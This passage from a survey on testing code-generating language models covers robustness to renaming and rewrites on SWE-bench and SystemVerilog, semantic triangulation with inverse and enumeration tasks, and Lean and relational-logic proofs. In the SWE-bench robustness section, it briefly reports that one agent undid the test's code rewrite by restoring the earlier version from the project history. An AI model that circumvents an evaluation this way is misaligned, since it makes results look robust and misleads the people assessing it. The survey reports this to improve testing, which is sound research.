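| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 0.0 | −7.4 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 0.0 | −6.4 | −3.4 | −2.2 | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | −2.0 | −6.0 | −0.8 | −2.8 | −6.0 |

Renaming hurt the agents' performance most. It made them take more actions, and more than 80% of the additional ones went into finding and reading code. On one issue from the web framework Django, the agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but arrived at the same patch.

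As a control, Chen and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 issues that arose after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes. They conclude that the changes do not themselves make the tasks harder. But on the older issues, the model lost about a quarter of its successes. A similar loss here would be only four or five issues, which chance could easily hide.

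The number of actions is more informative. It rose by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% on the new issues. If the new names were equally confusing in both sets, the increases should be similar, although the sets also differ in difficulty. The gap suggests that the agents had benefited from knowing the older projects, but they need not have memorized the fixes. Knowing where Django keeps its database code helps anyone working on Django, and renaming also removes that advantage.

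Mahmud and colleagues used milder changes and repeated each task more often. They tested four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 28 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark. Each model worked in two scaffolds (the programs through which it reads files and runs commands), the simple mini-SWE agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. For every issue in each of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, they ran the agent 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 rewritten versions, each made using three of the 14 rewrites.

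The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations, and six of these drops were statistically significant. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Opus with the simple scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, and three of the 26 issues accounted for about two thirds of it. No model was consistently robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen had the smallest drop of the four models with the simple scaffold (0.2 points) and the largest with OpenCode (5.5 points). The average drop was smaller with the simple scaffold on both benchmarks.

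Even successful runs became more expensive, by 4% to 23% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the combination. Counting only solved issues would not have shown this increase.

Two of the rewrites were designed to make the task harder. They added unused strings or methods containing key terms from the issue, so an agent searching for those terms would find decoys. Opus followed a decoy in one project. In another case, Kimi noticed a failing test, blamed it on a string that a rewrite had split in two, and submitted a wrong patch. Splitting the string had not changed its value, so this mistake looks more like poor understanding.

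Some agents also bypassed the test. In one project, MiniMax checked the history, found that the latest change had made the code strange, and restored the earlier version. A tester who looks only at the final result would count this as robustness.

Mahmud and colleagues did not test issues written after the models were trained, so they cannot isolate the effect of memorization. In both scaffolds, the average drop was somewhat larger on SWE-bench Pro than on the older SWE-bench Verified. If memorization of old issues caused the drop, it should be larger on SWE-bench Verified, but the two benchmarks also contain different projects.

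### Assertions for chip designs

Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, applied the same idea to hardware. SystemVerilog is a language for describing and checking chip designs, and an assertion is a rule the design must obey. Suppose a design sets x to y if a is true, and otherwise to z if b is true. The assertion for the second case must require that b is true and a is false. A typical mistake is to forget to require that a is false.

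Aditi gave two small, older models 40 designs containing 295 such assignments and made three changes to the code. The first reversed the order of conditions joined by "and" or "or", which is safe here because the conditions have no side effects. The second replaced all names with neutral ones such as `id_000`, and Aditi translated the models' answers back to the original names before scoring them. The third added redundant parentheses. Two correct assertions may look different, so the scorer tried every combination of true and false to check whether their conditions were logically equivalent. It ignored SystemVerilog's two other values, which represent unknown and disconnected signals.

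| Model | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Reordering | 70.0% | 67.1% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Renaming | 69.8% | 68.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Parentheses | 69.8% | 58.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Reordering | 53.2% | 58.2% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Renaming | 53.9% | 63.7% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Parentheses | 53.9% | 49.8% | 27.0% |

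Average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. Renaming improved DeepSeek's accuracy by almost ten points, but 31 of its 159 correct answers became wrong and 60 wrong answers became correct. A tester without the reference assertions could have noticed these 91 changes, 31% of all the assignments, by comparing the two sets of answers. By the inequality for disagreement, the error rates before and after renaming must add up to at least 31%. They actually added up to 82%, because the model often gave a wrong answer both times.

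Aditi does not claim to know the cause. Memorized names would not explain why DeepSeek did better without them. Redundant parentheses hurt both models the most, even though they only spell out the grouping and don't make the logic harder. They do make the text longer and less usual. Both models always chose the most probable token, so ordinary sampling does not explain the changes, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the text may be enough to change which one is chosen. A useful control would be to add only spaces or line breaks. If that changed as many answers as the parentheses did, the models would be unstable in general rather than especially weak at handling logical structure.

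## Turning a programming task into a different task

Paraphrasing a prompt or renaming variables leaves the task the same, so a model can solve both versions with the same algorithm and make the same mistake twice. Dai and colleagues change what the program has to compute. For example, the original task may be to find the distance between two nodes of a graph, and the new task to list all pairs of nodes that are a given distance apart. If both programs are correct, the second lists a pair for a given distance exactly when the first returns that distance for the pair.

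In the triangle used earlier, the shortest distances are 1 from a to b, 2 from a to c and 3 from b to c. The program that counts edges, which passed the swap test, returns 1 for a and c. But a correct program for the new task lists only (a,b) and (b,a) under distance 1, not (a,c), so one of the two programs must be wrong.

The test would miss the error if the second program also counted edges. The hope is that this happens less often when the second task requires different code.

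### Three requirements

Dai and colleagues call their method semantic triangulation and define it as a pair (τ, φ). The transformation τ turns a task d into a new task τ(d). The relation φ is either true or false for a program p written for d and a program q written for τ(d). The relation must meet two formal requirements, and the transformation must meet a third, less formal one.

The relation must match each behaviour of p with exactly one behaviour of q, and vice versa, where semantically equivalent programs count as having the same behaviour. A wrong program for d then passes the check only if the model makes the one matching mistake on τ(d).

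The relation must also pair correct behaviours only with correct ones, so that if p and q match, they are either both correct or both wrong. If each task has only one correct behaviour, the relation pairs those two behaviours, so two correct programs always pass and the relation is sound. If a task has several correct behaviours, p and q may both be correct but not paired with each other, which causes a false alarm.

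Finally, the transformation must be dissociative, meaning the new task differs enough from the original that the model does not carry its mistakes over. Dai and colleagues cannot derive this from a model's internal workings, so they look for tasks that seem to need a different algorithm and test the choice by experiment. For instance, writing a program that parses text is very different from writing the program that printed it.

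Sampling a second program from the same prompt or translating the prompt into Chinese meets the first two requirements, with semantic equivalence as the relation, but not the third. Changing the task so that every answer is off by one makes the outputs differ but hardly changes the algorithm.

### Postconditions that accept too much

Another way to check a program is to ask the model for a postcondition, a condition on the input and output that every correct program satisfies. Writing a postcondition is quite different from writing the program, but programs and postconditions do not correspond one to one.

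*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) gives the example of a function that returns the largest element of a non-empty list. A full postcondition accepts all correct outputs and no others. Here it requires that the result is in the list and that no element is larger. The first condition alone would also accept a program that returns the smallest element, and the second alone would accept 20 as the largest element of 5, 2, 10. The weakest postcondition, "true", accepts every program.

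Models often write postconditions that are correct but too weak. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) tested five models on 420 Python and Java methods from open-source projects, each with a working implementation and an average of about 24 faulty versions. On a single attempt, 48% of GPT-5's sets of postconditions held for the working implementation in all tests, but only 26% also rejected every faulty version. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 63% and 21%. Zhang and Zhai examined 50 cases in which a correct set of postconditions from one of these two models accepted a faulty version. In 78% of these cases, the postconditions did not constrain the return value enough.

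Formal verification does not solve this problem, because a valid proof can prove the wrong condition. In an example from *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that mistakenly allowed results below −1. The verifier confirmed that the code satisfied it, and only tests with known results exposed the mistake.

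A tester needs outputs known to be wrong to notice that a postcondition is too weak. Prasetya and colleagues could include such outputs in their tests because they had reference solutions. Without reference solutions, a tester cannot tell a weak postcondition from a good one. Dai and colleagues measured this problem on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems. Of the generated postconditions that at least one sampled program satisfied, 15% failed to distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one. In 36% of these cases, the method selected a wrong program.

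If the relation is one-to-one, making q vaguer does not give it more partners. Such relations are hard to find for ordinary programming tasks, and Dai and colleagues construct them mainly by reversing the task.

### Full and partial inverses

The inverse of a task swaps inputs and outputs. If the task d is a set of permitted input-output pairs (i, o), its inverse is

d⁻¹ = { (o, i) : (i, o) ∈ d }.

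Let p be a program for d and q a program for d⁻¹. The relation, which Dai and colleagues call FWD-INV, has two conditions:

- q(p(i)) = i for every input i
- q(o) ≠ q(o′) whenever o ≠ o′

The first condition requires a round trip to return to its starting point. The second keeps the relation one to one. If q decodes both "x" and "y" as "a", the first condition alone cannot distinguish a program that encodes "a" as "x" from one that encodes it as "y", because both complete the round trip.

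FWD-INV suits tasks such as lossless encoding, where no two inputs have the same output. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) uses such round trips to test how well models understand code. A model has to apply an encoding and then recover the original input exactly.

The plain inverse fails for tasks such as squaring a number. A correct program p maps −2 to 4, and a correct program q for the inverse task, finding a number whose square is the input, may map 4 to 2. The round trip then violates the relation although both programs are correct. No program q can undo a correct squaring program on every input, because q(4) would have to be both 2 and −2. But if the model confuses squaring with doubling, p might double its input and q halve it, and every round trip would succeed although both programs are wrong.

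Tasks with several inputs pose another problem. The full inverse of the distance task takes a number, such as 2, and returns a graph and two nodes that are that far apart. Infinitely many answers are possible, so the program would have almost no chance of returning the graph the tester started with.

A partial inverse recovers only one input and keeps the others fixed. For a task with inputs i₁ and i₂, the partial inverse with respect to i₁ is

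d₁⁻¹ = { ((o, i₂), i₁) : ((i₁, i₂), o) ∈ d }.

The relation changes accordingly:

- q(p(i₁, i₂), i₂) = i₁ for all inputs i₁ and i₂
- q(o, i₂) ≠ q(o′, i₂) whenever o ≠ o′

Addition has no usable full inverse, because 5 could be 2 + 3 or 1 + 4. But if i₂ is fixed at 3, only 2 + 3 gives 5, so the partial inverse is subtraction. Multiplication works the same way unless i₂ is 0. In that case every i₁ gives the product 0, so no program can recover i₁ from the product, and two correct programs again fail the check.

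One response is to discard tasks whose inverse has more than one answer. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses mathematics problems by hiding a number and asking for its value. A language model then rejects reversed problems if several values would fit or if the text reveals the hidden number.

Approximate inverses are another option, but they are better suited to finding inputs than to checking correctness. Bouras and Mechtaev (2026), in *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*, have a model invert difficult pieces of code to find inputs that reach a particular branch of a program. If no exact inverse exists, their prompt allows a numerical search or an approximation. This is safe because they run the original program on each input to see whether it reaches the branch. In a correctness check, a mismatch could be due to the approximation rather than an error in p.

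### Returning every matching input

Dai and colleagues solve the squaring problem by asking for all the inputs at once. The set-valued inverse of a task maps each output o to the set of all inputs for which o is a permitted output:

o ↦ { i : (i, o) ∈ d }.

For squaring, the correct set for 4 is {2, −2}. The relation, called FWD-SINV, has three conditions:

- i ∈ q(p(i)) for every input i
- p(i′) = p(i) for every i′ in q(p(i))
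- q(o) and q(o′) have no element in common whenever o ≠ o′

Given −2, the program p returns 4, and q(4) is {2, −2}. The set contains −2, and both of its elements square to 4, so the false alarm no longer occurs.

Each condition excludes a different kind of error. The first would fail for the input −2 if q(4) were {2}, and the second would fail if q(4) were {2, −2, 3}, because p(3) is 9. The third is needed when q lists the same input under two outputs. Suppose q wrongly returns {2, −2} for both 4 and 5. A correct squaring program would meet the first two conditions, but so would a program that returns 5 for 2 and −2 and is otherwise correct. The third condition rejects this q because its sets for 4 and 5 overlap.

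A set-valued inverse can be partial too. With i₂ fixed, q returns every i₁ that leads to the given output, and the three conditions apply for each value of i₂. Multiplication by 0 no longer causes a contradiction, although the correct set contains every number. Listing all pairs of nodes at a given distance is also a partial set-valued inverse, where the graph is fixed and the pair of nodes is the input to recover.

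That relation also exposes the other faulty shortest-path program, which returns 2 from c to a but 6 from a to c. Given a distance of 2, a correct inverse program lists (c,a) and (a,c). When the tester starts from (c,a), the first condition holds but the second fails, because p returns 6 for (a,c).

Dai and colleagues prompt a language model to restate the problem so that the function returns an exhaustive list of values for one parameter, given the original output and the other parameters. The model chooses which parameter to recover in a separate step. Neither step requires solving the original problem, but the model can lose a detail when it rewrites the description.

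### Tasks with more than one correct answer

For the task "given a number i, return i+1 or i+2", a program p that always returns i+1 is correct. A program q that takes an output o and returns o−2 is a correct plain inverse, since o could have come from o−2. But p maps 1 to 2 and q maps 2 to 0, so the round trip fails.

The set-valued inverse does not help here. The correct set for the output o is {o−1, o−2}, because either input could have produced o. For the input 1, p returns 2, and q(2) is {1, 0}. The second condition of FWD-SINV then requires p(0) to be 2, but p(0) is 1. The third condition fails too, since q(2) and q(3) both contain 1. Both conditions fail because q covers every choice the task permits, while p implements only one of them.

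Dai and colleagues therefore add a third task, answer enumeration, which asks for all permitted outputs for a given input:

i ↦ { o : (i, o) ∈ d }.

A program e for this task is an enumerator. In the example, the only correct enumerator returns {i+1, i+2}. The enumeration task is exact even though the original task is inexact, because each input has only one complete set of permitted outputs.

The enumerator and the set-valued inverse contain the same information in different forms. If one imagines the task as a table with a row for each input, a column for each output and a tick wherever the output is permitted, e reads the table by row and q reads it by column. The relation ENUM-SINV requires them to find the same ticks:

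- i ∈ q(o) for every input i and every o in e(i)
- o ∈ e(i) for every output o and every i in q(o)

If the enumerator omits i+2 and returns only {i+1}, the first condition still holds, because everything it lists is permitted. The second condition fails because the inverse returns {1, 0} for the output 2, but e(0) is {1}, which does not contain 2. If the enumerator also lists i+3, the first condition fails because e(1) contains 4, but q(4) is {3, 2}, which does not contain 1.

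An enumerator is usually too slow to serve as the solution, and it answers a different question anyway. Once an enumerator has passed ENUM-SINV, Dai and colleagues use it to check ordinary programs for the original task. This last relation, FWD-ENUM, has a single condition:

p(i) ∈ e(i) for every input i.

Programs that return i+1 and programs that return i+2 both pass, so correct programs no longer count against each other.

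FWD-ENUM alone would have the same weakness as a postcondition. An enumerator that lists too many outputs, such as {i+1, i+2, i+3}, would accept a program that always returns i+3, so the enumerator first has to match an inverse program.

The first check can still go wrong if both programs make the same mistake. Suppose the model overlooks the words "or i+2" in both new tasks. The enumerator returns {i+1} and the inverse returns {o−1}, so they match. FWD-ENUM would then reject a correct program that returns i+2.

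### Taking a stream apart

Programming contests often bundle many test cases into one input, and the program has to answer each one. This makes inversion much harder. If the task is to square every number in a list, the output 4, 9 could have come from four lists, because each number could have been positive or negative. For a list of 20 non-zero numbers, there are 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million.

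If each element is processed independently of the others, the tester can reduce the task to a single element. Dai and colleagues call this construction STREAM. From a program p for lists, they obtain a program p° for single elements by putting the element in a list of its own and taking the first item of the result:

p°(i) = the first element of p([i]).

They then apply one of the other relations, φ, to this simpler program and add a condition that connects it with the original:

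- φ(p°, q) holds
- p([i₁, …, iₙ]) = [p°(i₁), …, p°(iₙ)] for every list

For squaring, φ would be FWD-SINV, and q would only have to return the two square roots of one number. The second condition catches programs that handle single elements correctly but mix them up in longer lists, for instance because they don't reset a variable between test cases.

STREAM gives a false alarm if the elements are not independent. In the earlier example of a running maximum, the third output for 1, 3, 2, 5 is 3 because a 3 came before the 2. The element 2 on its own gives 2, so a correct program violates the second condition. A language model decides whether a task qualifies, and a wrong decision can make a correct program fail the test.

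### Problem 1999D, from task to program

Codeforces problem 1999D combines most of these constructions. The input is two strings, s and t, where s contains lowercase letters and possibly question marks. The program has to replace every question mark with a letter so that t becomes a subsequence of s, meaning that the letters of t appear in s in order but not necessarily next to each other. If this is impossible, the program returns NO. For "a?a" and "ab", the answer is "aba". The task is inexact, since "aa" and "ab" are both correct for "??" and "a".

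This is the fill-in-the-blanks problem mentioned earlier, on which GPT-4o's most common wrong behaviour was about three times as likely as a correct program. The wrong program goes through s from left to right and fills each question mark with the next letter of t, but it doesn't move on in t when a letter already in s matches. Given "a?" and "ab", it ignores the first match, fills the question mark with "a" and gets "aa", which does not contain "ab", so it returns NO. The correct answer is "ab".

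A postcondition would probably not have caught the bug. GPT-4o had a 0.73 probability of writing a postcondition that did not fully check whether NO was justified. Both the correct program and the common wrong one satisfied it.

Dai and colleagues' tool, Just-Tri-It, first removes the list of up to 10,000 test cases, as in STREAM, so that the new function takes a single s and a single t. The language model then writes descriptions of two further tasks. The enumeration task is to list every valid way to fill in s, or return NO if there is none. The partial set-valued inverse task is to find, for a fixed s, the strings t that would permit a given result.

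The inverse has two parts because the original task has two kinds of result. If the result is a completed string, the inverse program returns all its subsequences. For example, if the original string s is "??" and the result is "ab", it returns "a", "b" and "ab". If the result is NO, the program returns all strings no longer than s that cannot be a subsequence of s, however its question marks are filled.

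The tool samples programs for each task and looks for an enumerator e and an inverse q that satisfy ENUM-SINV. The input with s = "a?" and t = "ab" shows how a correct pair fits together:

1. The enumerator returns only "ab", because the question mark has to become "b".
2. For the result "ab", the inverse returns "a", "b" and "ab". This includes the original t, so the first condition holds.
3. For each of these three strings, the enumerator must list "ab" as a valid way to fill in "a?". It does, so the second condition holds for this result.

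An enumerator with the same index bug would return NO in step 1. The inverse for NO and "a?" is the set of 650 two-letter strings that do not begin with "a". This set does not contain "ab", so the enumerator fails the test. The postcondition checked NO only partially, but this test checks it completely, provided that the inverse program is correct.

In the experiment, only one candidate pair of enumerator and inverse matched. The tool then used this enumerator to check the programs for the original task with FWD-ENUM. On the small example, the common wrong program returns NO, which is not in the enumerator's list, so the tool discarded it. The tool selected the rare correct program because its output, "ab", is in the list.

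The three tasks require different code. The original needs a single pass through the string, the enumerator tries all 26 letters for each question mark, and the inverse collects subsequences. But the two additional programs are practical only for very short strings. For s = "ab??e", the sampled inverse program for NO must consider more than 12 million candidates for t, and up to 676 ways to fill in the question marks for each. The contest allows strings of up to 200,000 characters, so a program that works on short strings but is too slow for long ones could pass. The tool also needs a way to handle sets that are infinite or too large to list.

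### Tasks that resist inversion

Yes-or-no tasks are hard to invert because many inputs share each answer. For a program that decides whether a number is prime, the set-valued inverse of "yes" is the set of all primes. Limiting the input size often doesn't help much. Ten labelled nodes can form 2⁴⁵ undirected graphs, or about 35 trillion, and a program that inverts "is this graph connected?" would have to sort all of them into two sets. Keeping part of the input fixed makes the sets smaller, but they can still be too large.

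Dai and colleagues point out that suboptimal solutions to optimization tasks are often hard to invert correctly. Suppose the task is to find the smallest number of coins that add up to a given amount, using coins worth 1, 4 and 5. For the amount 8, the answer is 2 (4 + 4). A common wrong program always takes the largest coin that fits, which gives four coins (5 + 1 + 1 + 1). The inverse task is to list all amounts that require at least four coins and can be made with exactly four. Listing every amount that four coins can make would be wrong, since four coins worth 1 make 4, and so does a single coin. The inverse program has to rule out every smaller number of coins for each amount, so it also has to solve the original problem.

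The obvious way to write the inverse program is to run a program for the original task on every amount and keep the amounts for which it returns 4. If that program also takes the largest coin first, it makes the same mistake, and the two wrong programs match. Dai and colleagues found that wrong programs often matched because the model had used a solution to the original task as a component of its solution to the inverse task. Finding shortest paths is also an optimization task. A model can list all pairs of nodes at distance 2 by computing every distance and keeping the pairs it needs. If it does, the new task is less different from the original than it looks.

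The constructions also assume that a program is a function from inputs to outputs. A booking system does not fit this assumption because it stores data, so the same request can have a different result the second time. Dai and colleagues suggest relations between whole execution traces for such systems, but leave them to future work.

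## Proving that two programs satisfy a relation

Running two programs on a few hundred inputs can show that they violate a relation, but showing that they satisfy it on every input generally requires a proof. "Formally checked" can refer to proofs about three different things.

A proof can establish a property of the relation itself, for example that under this relation a wrong program can only match another wrong program, whatever the task. A single proof of this kind covers all the code that models will write. A proof can also show that two particular programs p and q satisfy the relation on every input, but each new pair of programs needs a new proof. Finally, a proof could show that the language model's answers to the source and follow-up tasks will satisfy the relation for every possible prompt.

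Proofs about relations are feasible and often short. It is also feasible to prove that some pairs of programs satisfy a relation, and language models are getting better at writing these proofs. Proving that a language model satisfies a relation is infeasible, mainly because the claim is usually false. Researchers have found violations of most of the relations they tested on language models, and one violation is enough to refute a claim about all prompts. Even if a model had no violations, its size would make that hard to prove. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) proved properties of neural networks designed to avoid aircraft collisions, but each network had only 300 neurons and took a handful of numbers as input.

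### What the Lean proofs establish

Dai and colleagues proved properties of their relations in Lean, a programming language in which people can write mathematical proofs and have a computer check every step. Let p stand for programs that solve the original task and q for programs that solve the new one. For each relation, the Lean code proves four statements:

1. Every p matches at least one q.
2. Every q matches at least one p.
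3. If p₁ and p₂ match the same q, they are semantically equivalent.
4. If q is correct for the new task and p matches q, then p is correct for the original task.

A one-to-one correspondence also requires that all programs q matching the same p are equivalent. The Lean proofs don't include this, but it follows easily from the definitions. For example, the first condition of FWD-SINV, the relation for set-valued inverses, requires q to list each input i under the output p(i), and the third condition forbids listing i under two different outputs. The set q(o) therefore contains exactly the inputs that p maps to o, so p completely determines q.

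This argument does not use the second condition of FWD-SINV, that all inputs in q(p(i)) lead to the same output. That condition follows from the other two if they hold for all inputs and outputs. It is still useful in a test that tries only some inputs and outputs.

"Every p" and "every q" in the four statements refer only to the programs that a proof covers:

| Relation | Programs p covered | Programs q covered |
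|---|---|---|
| FWD-INV | Those that produce every output from exactly one input | Those with the same property |
| FWD-SINV | All | Those that list each input under exactly one output |
| ENUM-SINV | All enumerators | All set-valued inverses |
| STREAM | Those that process each element separately | Depends on the relation used for single elements |

Only ENUM-SINV gives a correspondence between all programs of both kinds. The FWD-INV correspondence is partial, and many ordinary programs, such as one that squares a number, have no partner. A program without a partner cannot pass the check, so these gaps cause false alarms but do not let more wrong programs through.

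Statement 4 would show that p is correct if the tester knew that q was correct, but a language model wrote q too. The statement is more useful for showing that q is wrong when p is wrong and matches q.

For exact tasks, the statements also imply that the relation is sound, provided the proof covers the correct programs. Any correct q matches some p by statement 2, and this p is correct by statement 4. An exact task has only one correct behaviour, so every other correct program for the original task is equivalent to p and also matches q.

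The Lean proof for FWD-SINV counts q as correct if every input it lists is permitted, even if the list is incomplete. In the earlier inexact task, "return i+1 or i+2", a q that returns only {o−1} is correct by this definition, and it matches the correct program that always returns i+1. But the model is prompted for an exhaustive list, {o−1, o−2}. A program that returns this list puts each input under two outputs, so the proof doesn't cover it. The theorem is true for inexact tasks, but it does not apply to the programs the model should write for them. The proof for ENUM-SINV requires complete lists on both sides and has no such gap.

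ENUM-SINV checks only the enumerator e. The last step, FWD-ENUM, is simple to prove. If e is correct, everything it lists is permitted, so a program p that always returns something from the list is correct too.

### What the proofs assume

In Lean, a task is a relation between inputs and outputs, and inverting it means exchanging the two sides. In practice, a language model rewrites an English description of the task, and no theorem guarantees that the new description is faithful. Dai and colleagues attributed 17% of their tool's failures to bad rewrites. In most of these cases (15% of all failures), the tool missed a correct program because it found no match. In the remaining 2% of failures, a wrong program matched a solution to the badly rewritten task.

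The proof for STREAM assumes that the list elements are independent, so it does not apply to tasks such as the running maximum.

The Lean code also omits the assumption that the new task needs a different algorithm, which Dai and colleagues state in each of their theorems and support with experiments. Without this assumption, the four statements would also be true of two programs sampled from the same prompt, with semantic equivalence as the relation.

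Finally, the programs in the Lean proofs are mathematical functions. A Python program can run out of memory or exceed a time limit, so even a correct theorem about a relation does not establish that two actual programs satisfy it.

### Turning two programs into one

Most methods for proving facts about programs build on Hoare logic, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. A statement in this logic has the form

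{P} c {Q}

and means that if condition P is true before the program c runs, and c finishes, then Q is true afterwards. This describes single runs, whereas a relation involves several. The simplest solution is to join the runs into one longer program.

Suppose the task is to add 3 to an integer. The model writes p(x) = x + 3, and for the inverse task it writes q(y) = y − 3. FWD-INV requires that q(p(x)) = x for every x, so the tester puts the two programs one after the other:

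{true} y := x + 3; z := y − 3 {z = x}

The condition "true" means that x can be any integer. The proof works backwards. For z = x to be true after the last assignment, y − 3 = x must be true before it. For that to be true after the first assignment, (x + 3) − 3 = x must be true at the start, and it is true for every integer x.

FWD-INV also requires that q returns different results for different inputs. This compares two runs of q, so the tester makes a copy of q with new variable names and runs it after the original:

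{y ≠ y′} z := y − 3; z′ := y′ − 3 {z ≠ z′}

Working backwards again, we have to show that y − 3 ≠ y′ − 3. This follows from y ≠ y′, because subtracting the same number from two different integers leaves them different.

Self-composition combines a program with a copy of itself whose variables are renamed so that the second run does not overwrite the results of the first. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004) developed it in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* to prove that programs do not leak secrets.

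The other relations also reduce to single programs. For the second condition of FWD-SINV, for instance, the combined program runs p on any input i, runs q on the result, picks any input i′ from the set that q returns, and runs p on i′. The proof has to show that both runs of p give the same output.

These proofs depend on how the computer represents numbers. They are valid for Python's integers, which have no size limit, but not for its floating-point numbers. For example, 0.1 + 3 − 3 gives 0.10000000000000009, so adding 3 and then subtracting it does not always return the original number. Subtracting 3 from two different, extremely small numbers can also give −3 for both.

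The proofs also don't show that p is correct. If the task was to add 4 and the model misread it both times, p and q would be unchanged and the proofs would still be valid. The proof establishes that the programs match on all inputs, but it doesn't make matching stronger evidence of correctness.

### Loops and where to cut them

A proof about a loop has to cover any number of passes. The usual method is to find a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass, so it is also true when the loop ends. Checking a proposed invariant is often easy, but finding one strong enough to prove the result can be hard.

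Suppose two programs each compute twice the sum of a list of numbers. Program A doubles each number v before adding it, s := s + 2v. Program B adds the numbers first, t := t + v, and then returns 2t. If A runs to completion before B starts, the proof needs the invariants that s is twice the sum of the numbers read so far and that t is the sum of the numbers read so far. The verifier then has to reason about sums of lists of any length, even though the goal is only to prove that the two programs agree.

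If the two loops run side by side, the invariant is s = 2t, which we can prove without specifying what either program computes. It is true at the start, when both are 0. If it is true before a pass, it is also true afterwards, because s + 2v = 2t + 2v = 2(t + v).

Terauchi and Aiken (2005), in *Secure Information Flow as a Safety Problem*, found that the automatic tools of the time could not handle self-composed programs when the copies ran one after the other. Other researchers have developed several ways to align the runs.

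Nick Benton (2004) introduced relational Hoare logic in *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations*. Its statements have the form

c ~ c′ : Φ ⇒ Ψ

and mean that if Φ relates the starting states of the programs c and c′, then either both run forever or both finish in states that Ψ relates. For A and B, Φ would be "both receive the same list" and Ψ would be "both return the same number". Benton's basic rule for loops requires both loops to continue or stop together. This suits the comparison of a program with an optimized version of itself, which was one of Benton's main uses.

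*Relational Verification Using Product Programs* (Barthe, Crespo and Kunz, 2011) shows how to merge the two programs into a single program that an ordinary verifier can handle. This product program can alternate between the originals or let one run ahead, so their loops do not need to have the same structure. A person or tool still has to choose an arrangement that makes the invariant simple.

Sousa and Dillig (2016), in *Cartesian Hoare Logic for Verifying k-Safety Properties*, deal with k runs of the same program. Numbering the runs, the second requirement of FWD-INV becomes

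‖y₁ ≠ y₂‖ z := y − 3 ‖z₁ ≠ z₂‖

with no need to write out the copies. Their tool runs loops side by side where it can. They applied it to Java methods that compare two objects for sorting. One rule for such methods is that swapping the objects must reverse the result, which involves two runs. Another is that if a comes after b and b comes after c, then a must come after c, which involves three. Both are metamorphic relations.

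All these methods work best when the runs resemble each other. Renaming a variable or replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop barely changes the program's structure, so the loops are easy to pair up. Semantic triangulation deliberately uses tasks that need different algorithms, which makes the proofs harder. For example, one program might shorten "aaab" to "3a1b" and another might reverse this. The encoder reads the text letter by letter, while the decoder writes several letters at a time. A suitable invariant for the encoder is that decoding the output so far, together with the current unfinished group, gives the letters read so far. To use it, the verifier needs a precise definition of decoding, and proving that the decoder meets this definition takes another invariant.

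### Limits of automation

No tool can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. This follows from the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve for all programs. Let M be any program, and let r(x) be a function that runs M for at most x steps and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. The function r always finishes because it runs M for a limited number of steps, and r is equivalent to a program that always returns 0 exactly when M never stops. A tool that could decide equivalence for all programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

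The difficulty is only in confirming equivalence. If M stops, trying x = 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually reveal the difference between r and the program that returns 0. In general, as long as both programs always finish, a long enough search will find any input on which they differ. No such search can confirm the equivalence of every equivalent pair, and any reliable proof system will miss some of these pairs. People can still prove equivalence for the pairs they care about, since few useful programs resemble r.

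The problem disappears for systems with a finite number of states, such as many communication protocols. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe how self-composition reduces checking a k-safety property to an ordinary check on single runs. They also show that many k-safety properties can be described exactly by a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads k runs in parallel and recognizes every violation. Together, k copies of a system with n states have at most nᵏ combined states, and an algorithm can examine them all. However, two copies of a system with a million states can have up to a trillion combined states.

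### Equivalence proofs in Liquid Haskell

The choice of programming language greatly affects how hard such a proof is. In Haskell, calling a function normally cannot change a variable somewhere else, so one can replace a call with its result, as in algebra. Liquid Haskell extends the language so that a type can include a logical condition. A proof of q(p(x)) = x is then a Haskell function whose type contains the equation. Liquid Haskell expands the definitions of p and q, and an automatic solver checks the remaining arithmetic.

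Haskell programs mostly use recursion instead of loops, so induction replaces invariants in proofs about them. To prove that A and B agree on a list, we assume that they agree on the list without its first number v and show that putting v back preserves the agreement. The calculation is the same as for s = 2t.

In *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification*, Poon and Miceli Barone (2026) used such proofs to train a language model. Two copies of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, play against each other. The generator, Alice, receives a Haskell program P and must write a second program Q. In half of the rounds, Q must be equivalent to P, and Alice must supply a proof, which Liquid Haskell checks. In the other half, Q must behave differently, and Alice must name an input on which the results differ. Running both programs on that input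 shows whether they do. The evaluator, Bob, sees only P and Q and must decide whether they are equivalent.

Both kinds of label are reliable, whereas benchmarks of rewritten code usually use tests to judge whether two programs are equivalent. Poon and Miceli Barone obtained the programs by having a larger model translate Python exercises into Haskell. They kept about 28,000 translations that compiled and ran without errors on a generated input.

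Alice's training favours pairs that Bob finds difficult. Bob usually judges each pair ten times, and the difficulty score is

10 × (1 − correct answers / attempts).

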